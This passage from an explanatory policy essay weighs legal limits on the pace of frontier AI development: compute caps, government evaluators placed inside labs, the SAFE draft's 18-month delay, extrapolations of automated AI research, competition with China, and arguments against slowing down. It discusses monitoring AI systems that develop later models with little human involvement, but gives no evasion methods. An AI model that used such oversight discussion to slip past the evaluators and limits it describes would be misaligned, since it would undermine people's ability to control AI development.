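Officials could instead limit inputs such as computing power, which are easier to count, but a fixed limit would also weaken as algorithms improve. Kaplan wrote that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, SB 53's threshold for a frontier model. He attributed most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms, although he called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.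 If better methods let Larkfield train an equally good model with a third of the computation each year, a fixed cap on computation would still allow the equivalent of a threefold increase every year. To hold capabilities steady, officials would have to keep lowering the cap, and they would need to know about the company's secret methods to decide by how much.

### Inspectors inside the laboratory

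Inspectors could verify some limits on the pace of AI development, though critics often say nobody could verify any. Training a large model takes so much computing hardware and electricity that a company could hardly hide a new data centre from an inspector, and the operators' records show what the hardware was doing. It is harder to check how people use a finished model. If a Larkfield engineer asks the company's newest model to fix a bug in its training software, an inspector has to decide whether that counts as automating research. Thousands of such requests might pass through the same computers as customers' requests every hour.

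Inspectors who worked inside an AI company could see much more than those who only read its reports. The SAFE draft would place government evaluators inside companies. *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) calls independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions, and Amodei wants the law to require evaluators with access similar to employees'. Anthropic has voluntarily started working with some. An evaluator could read internal messages, attend meetings and notice that everyone was using a model that had not finished its waiting period. However, an evaluator who spent years with the same engineers might also adopt their views.

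Supporters of regulation disagree about who should employ the inspectors. The Institute for Security and Technology pointed out that there are only about five frontier labs, so the government could probably test their models faster and more independently than a private industry of assessors that doesn't yet exist. The Foundation for American Innovation argued that private specialists have more expertise and capacity than the government, and compete with each other. With so few labs to test, the institute seems to have the better argument, as long as the government can pay enough to hire people the labs also want. If it can't, private assessors may be the only ones with enough skilled staff.

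The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act might be a useful first step. It would direct CAISI to track how far AI systems research and develop later models by themselves, which would give officials better evidence about the pace of automated AI development but no limit to enforce. The Office of Rep. Whitesides presents the bill as a response to a statement signed in July by more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including some chief executives. The statement asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development.

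### What could happen in 18 months

Most measures in the SAFE draft would start 18 months after it became law, or in January 2029 if the president signed it in July 2027. Hashim and colleagues called this wait the draft's biggest problem.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gives some idea of how much could change by then. Claude Opus 5.5 chose experiments and drew conclusions on eight open-ended AI research tasks, while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments. Compared with the best attempt on each task among 24 human experts, the model used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently. Its predecessors' results implied that this efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

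If models' efficiency at choosing experiments kept doubling every three months, it would grow 64-fold (2^6) in eighteen months, to almost 150 times that of the best human attempts. If limits that took effect immediately halved the rate, so that efficiency doubled every six months, it would grow only eightfold in that time.

This is a long extrapolation from less than a year of data, and choosing experiments better does not speed up all research equally. Larkfield would still need computing power to run the experiments, and some would take weeks however well the model chose them. But even if the trend slowed by half, the models officials regulated at the end of the wait could be very different from those legislators had in mind when they wrote the law.

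An agency needs time to hire evaluators, consult companies and write workable standards. A rushed limit might use a measure that developers could evade within weeks. Legislators could ease this problem by putting the simplest rules into effect first. For example, a fixed waiting period before a model is allowed to help with research requires less scientific judgement than a limit on capabilities.

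The draft would also let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency halting orders almost immediately. Jacobs said this authority was for stopping models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". It could stop an attack like the one on Hugging Face, but it doesn't suit limiting the pace of development. If Larkfield's models improved a little every week, officials might never be able to show that the danger had become immediate in any particular week. Anthropic's draft federal bill had a similar gap. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that officials could block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

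Congress may move faster than people expect. *Congress moves at tech pace* observes that Obernolte and Trahan took only seven weeks to turn the relevant part of their discussion draft into a bill. Passing a bill takes much longer, and by then AI companies may have used several new generations of models.

### If developers abroad keep going

A law that slowed American developers could let Chinese ones overtake them. Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated from benchmark scores that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on 3 December. The real gap is probably larger, because the leading American labs have stronger unreleased models. But a lead of only months would be unlikely to survive a long slowdown.

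Suppose American labs are three months ahead of Chinese labs, and a law halves the American labs' speed. If Chinese labs carry on as before, they catch up in six months. If their progress depends partly on American progress and falls to three-quarters of its previous speed, they catch up in a year. If Chinese progress also slows by half, they never catch up.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that Chinese labs would slow down too, because they would have less capable American models to "distill" (training a model on a better model's answers) and worse algorithms and models to steal. This is reasonable, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how much Chinese progress depends on distillation or theft. Copying also becomes less useful as the follower gets closer to the leader, so a slowdown that narrowed the gap might leave Chinese labs relying more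 on their own research.

Amodei proposes that the United States keep restricting chip exports while it seeks a safety agreement with China. A shortage of advanced chips would slow Chinese labs whether or not they copied American models. He also welcomed White House steps to establish a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline is far easier to agree on than a joint limit on the pace of development, because each side can report an accident without letting the other's inspectors into its laboratories. A limit would need something closer to inspections, because neither government has much reason to trust the other's reports.

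A law that slowed only the closed labs would also shorten the time defenders have before a model with downloadable weights catches up. By limiting access to Mythos, Anthropic gave selected organisations time to secure their software before attackers had anything similar. If an open model with the same abilities follows three months later, those organisations have only three months, and no official can recall the model once people have downloaded it. This seems to be a strong argument against slowing closed developers alone, but a weaker one against a limit that also covered open-weight models. Enforcing such a limit against a Chinese company would, however, require China's cooperation.

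### The case against slowing down

People who oppose slowing AI can accept that AI is dangerous. They argue that delay has major downsides, that it may not reduce the danger, and that a government powerful enough to impose a delay could also do harm.

Delay could do enormous harm because people are already dying of things that AI might cure. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) compared developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. He considered only the interests of people alive now, and found that even a high chance of catastrophe could be worth accepting for the chance of much longer and better lives. Under many of his assumptions, the best course was to reach the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. He also warned that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than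 good.

A rough calculation shows how much this argument requires. About 60 million of the world's roughly 8 billion people die each year. If superintelligence would prevent all of those deaths, which is a very optimistic assumption, each year of delay would lead to 60 million deaths, or 0.75% of the population. Delay would save lives on balance only if each year of it reduced the chance of human extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. If AI would prevent only 5% of deaths, the threshold falls to about 0.04 points.

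People who want to slow down could accept this calculation and still justify a delay. If the chance of disaster is 25% and an extra year of safety research would reduce it to 20%, the year is worth it even on the optimistic assumption. A much smaller reduction would be enough for anyone who also counts the future generations that extinction would prevent. The disagreement is therefore largely about what people would achieve with the extra time. If developers spent the year competing on products and the law only made their training runs smaller, the risk might not fall at all.

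A slowdown could increase the risk. Researchers learn about misbehaving models partly by studying capable ones, so holding back capabilities may also hold back safety work. Amodei expects AI to be among the best tools for defending against carelessly built or malicious AI. Better chips and algorithms might also accumulate during a slowdown, and if a new government then lifted the limits, capabilities could jump. Society would have less time to adapt than if progress had been steady. Legislators could reduce this danger by requiring officials to relax the limits gradually, but they can't stop a later legislature from repealing the limits all at once.

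Nuclear power offers a warning about regulators that concentrate on one kind of risk. The United States approved construction of no new reactors between 1978 and 2012, partly because of regulation, but also because reactors had become very expensive and demand for electricity had grown more slowly than utilities expected. Coal power stations kept running, and their air pollution killed many more people per unit of electricity than nuclear power did. An official who approves a reactor that melts down will be blamed for it, while nobody can identify the people who died because a reactor was never built. An AI regulator might be similarly cautious about a model that could have sped up the search for a cancer drug.

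A regulator could also make the opposite mistake and come to serve the companies it oversees. Those companies employ most of the experts and supply many of the proposals. OpenAI suggested the measure for its own limits, and Anthropic circulated a draft bill that Hashim thought put the company's business interests ahead of safety. Requiring expensive tests for a licence might also protect the leading labs from new competitors. But these companies already write their own safety frameworks under SB 53, and they would have even more influence over the rules without a regulator.

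A government with the power to halt AI development could also abuse it. An administration could approve a friendly company's model in a week and delay a critic's for months, or reserve the most capable systems for the police and armed forces. Supporters of the SAFE draft promise due process, and a statute can provide public reasons and appeals, which informal pressure does not. Washington already forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable in June without a frontier AI law. But courts are often reluctant to second-guess officials on national security, and a company that depends on the next approval might not sue.

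Amodei accepts much of the case against slowing but still wants companies to slow down enough to get through what he considers the most dangerous period. He calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because he believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great and that companies can build it safely. He has a commercial interest in a position that lets Anthropic keep developing AI, but many people without that interest also reject both a halt and full speed.

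His position depends on governments being able to enforce a moderate limit. The choice becomes much harder if the only options are an unenforceable rule and a complete stop. A stop is easier to verify, because any large training run would break it, but it gives up more of the benefits and gives other countries more time to catch up.

### Which obstacles could campaigners remove?

Public pressure could help most with the obstacles that legislators created themselves. Congress can shorten an 18-month wait, pay evaluators more, require rather than just allow CAISI to set limits, and cover models that companies use only internally. A Transformer poll found that voters want the next president to back an AI slowdown. That gives legislators some reason to act, although it is unclear how many people would change their vote over the issue.

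Support from developers may make this easier. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, wrote in December that in 2027 governments would need to "define the safe frontier for AI development in law", according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). Campaigners can ask companies that say this to support a particular bill with a specific limit and penalty. Companies may agree on the need for a limit much more readily than on where to set it.

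Campaigners have less influence over foreign developers than over domestic ones. American voters can press their president to negotiate with China and to keep restricting chip exports, but they can't make China accept inspections. An agreement would probably depend more on whether Chinese leaders came to see uncontrolled AI as a danger to themselves.

Public pressure also can't provide a way to measure AI capabilities. It can secure money for the research, but that may take years to produce a measure that developers can't easily game. Until then, campaigners might do better to ask for rules that need less measurement, such as a waiting period before new models may be used to automate research, than for a precise limit on AI capabilities.
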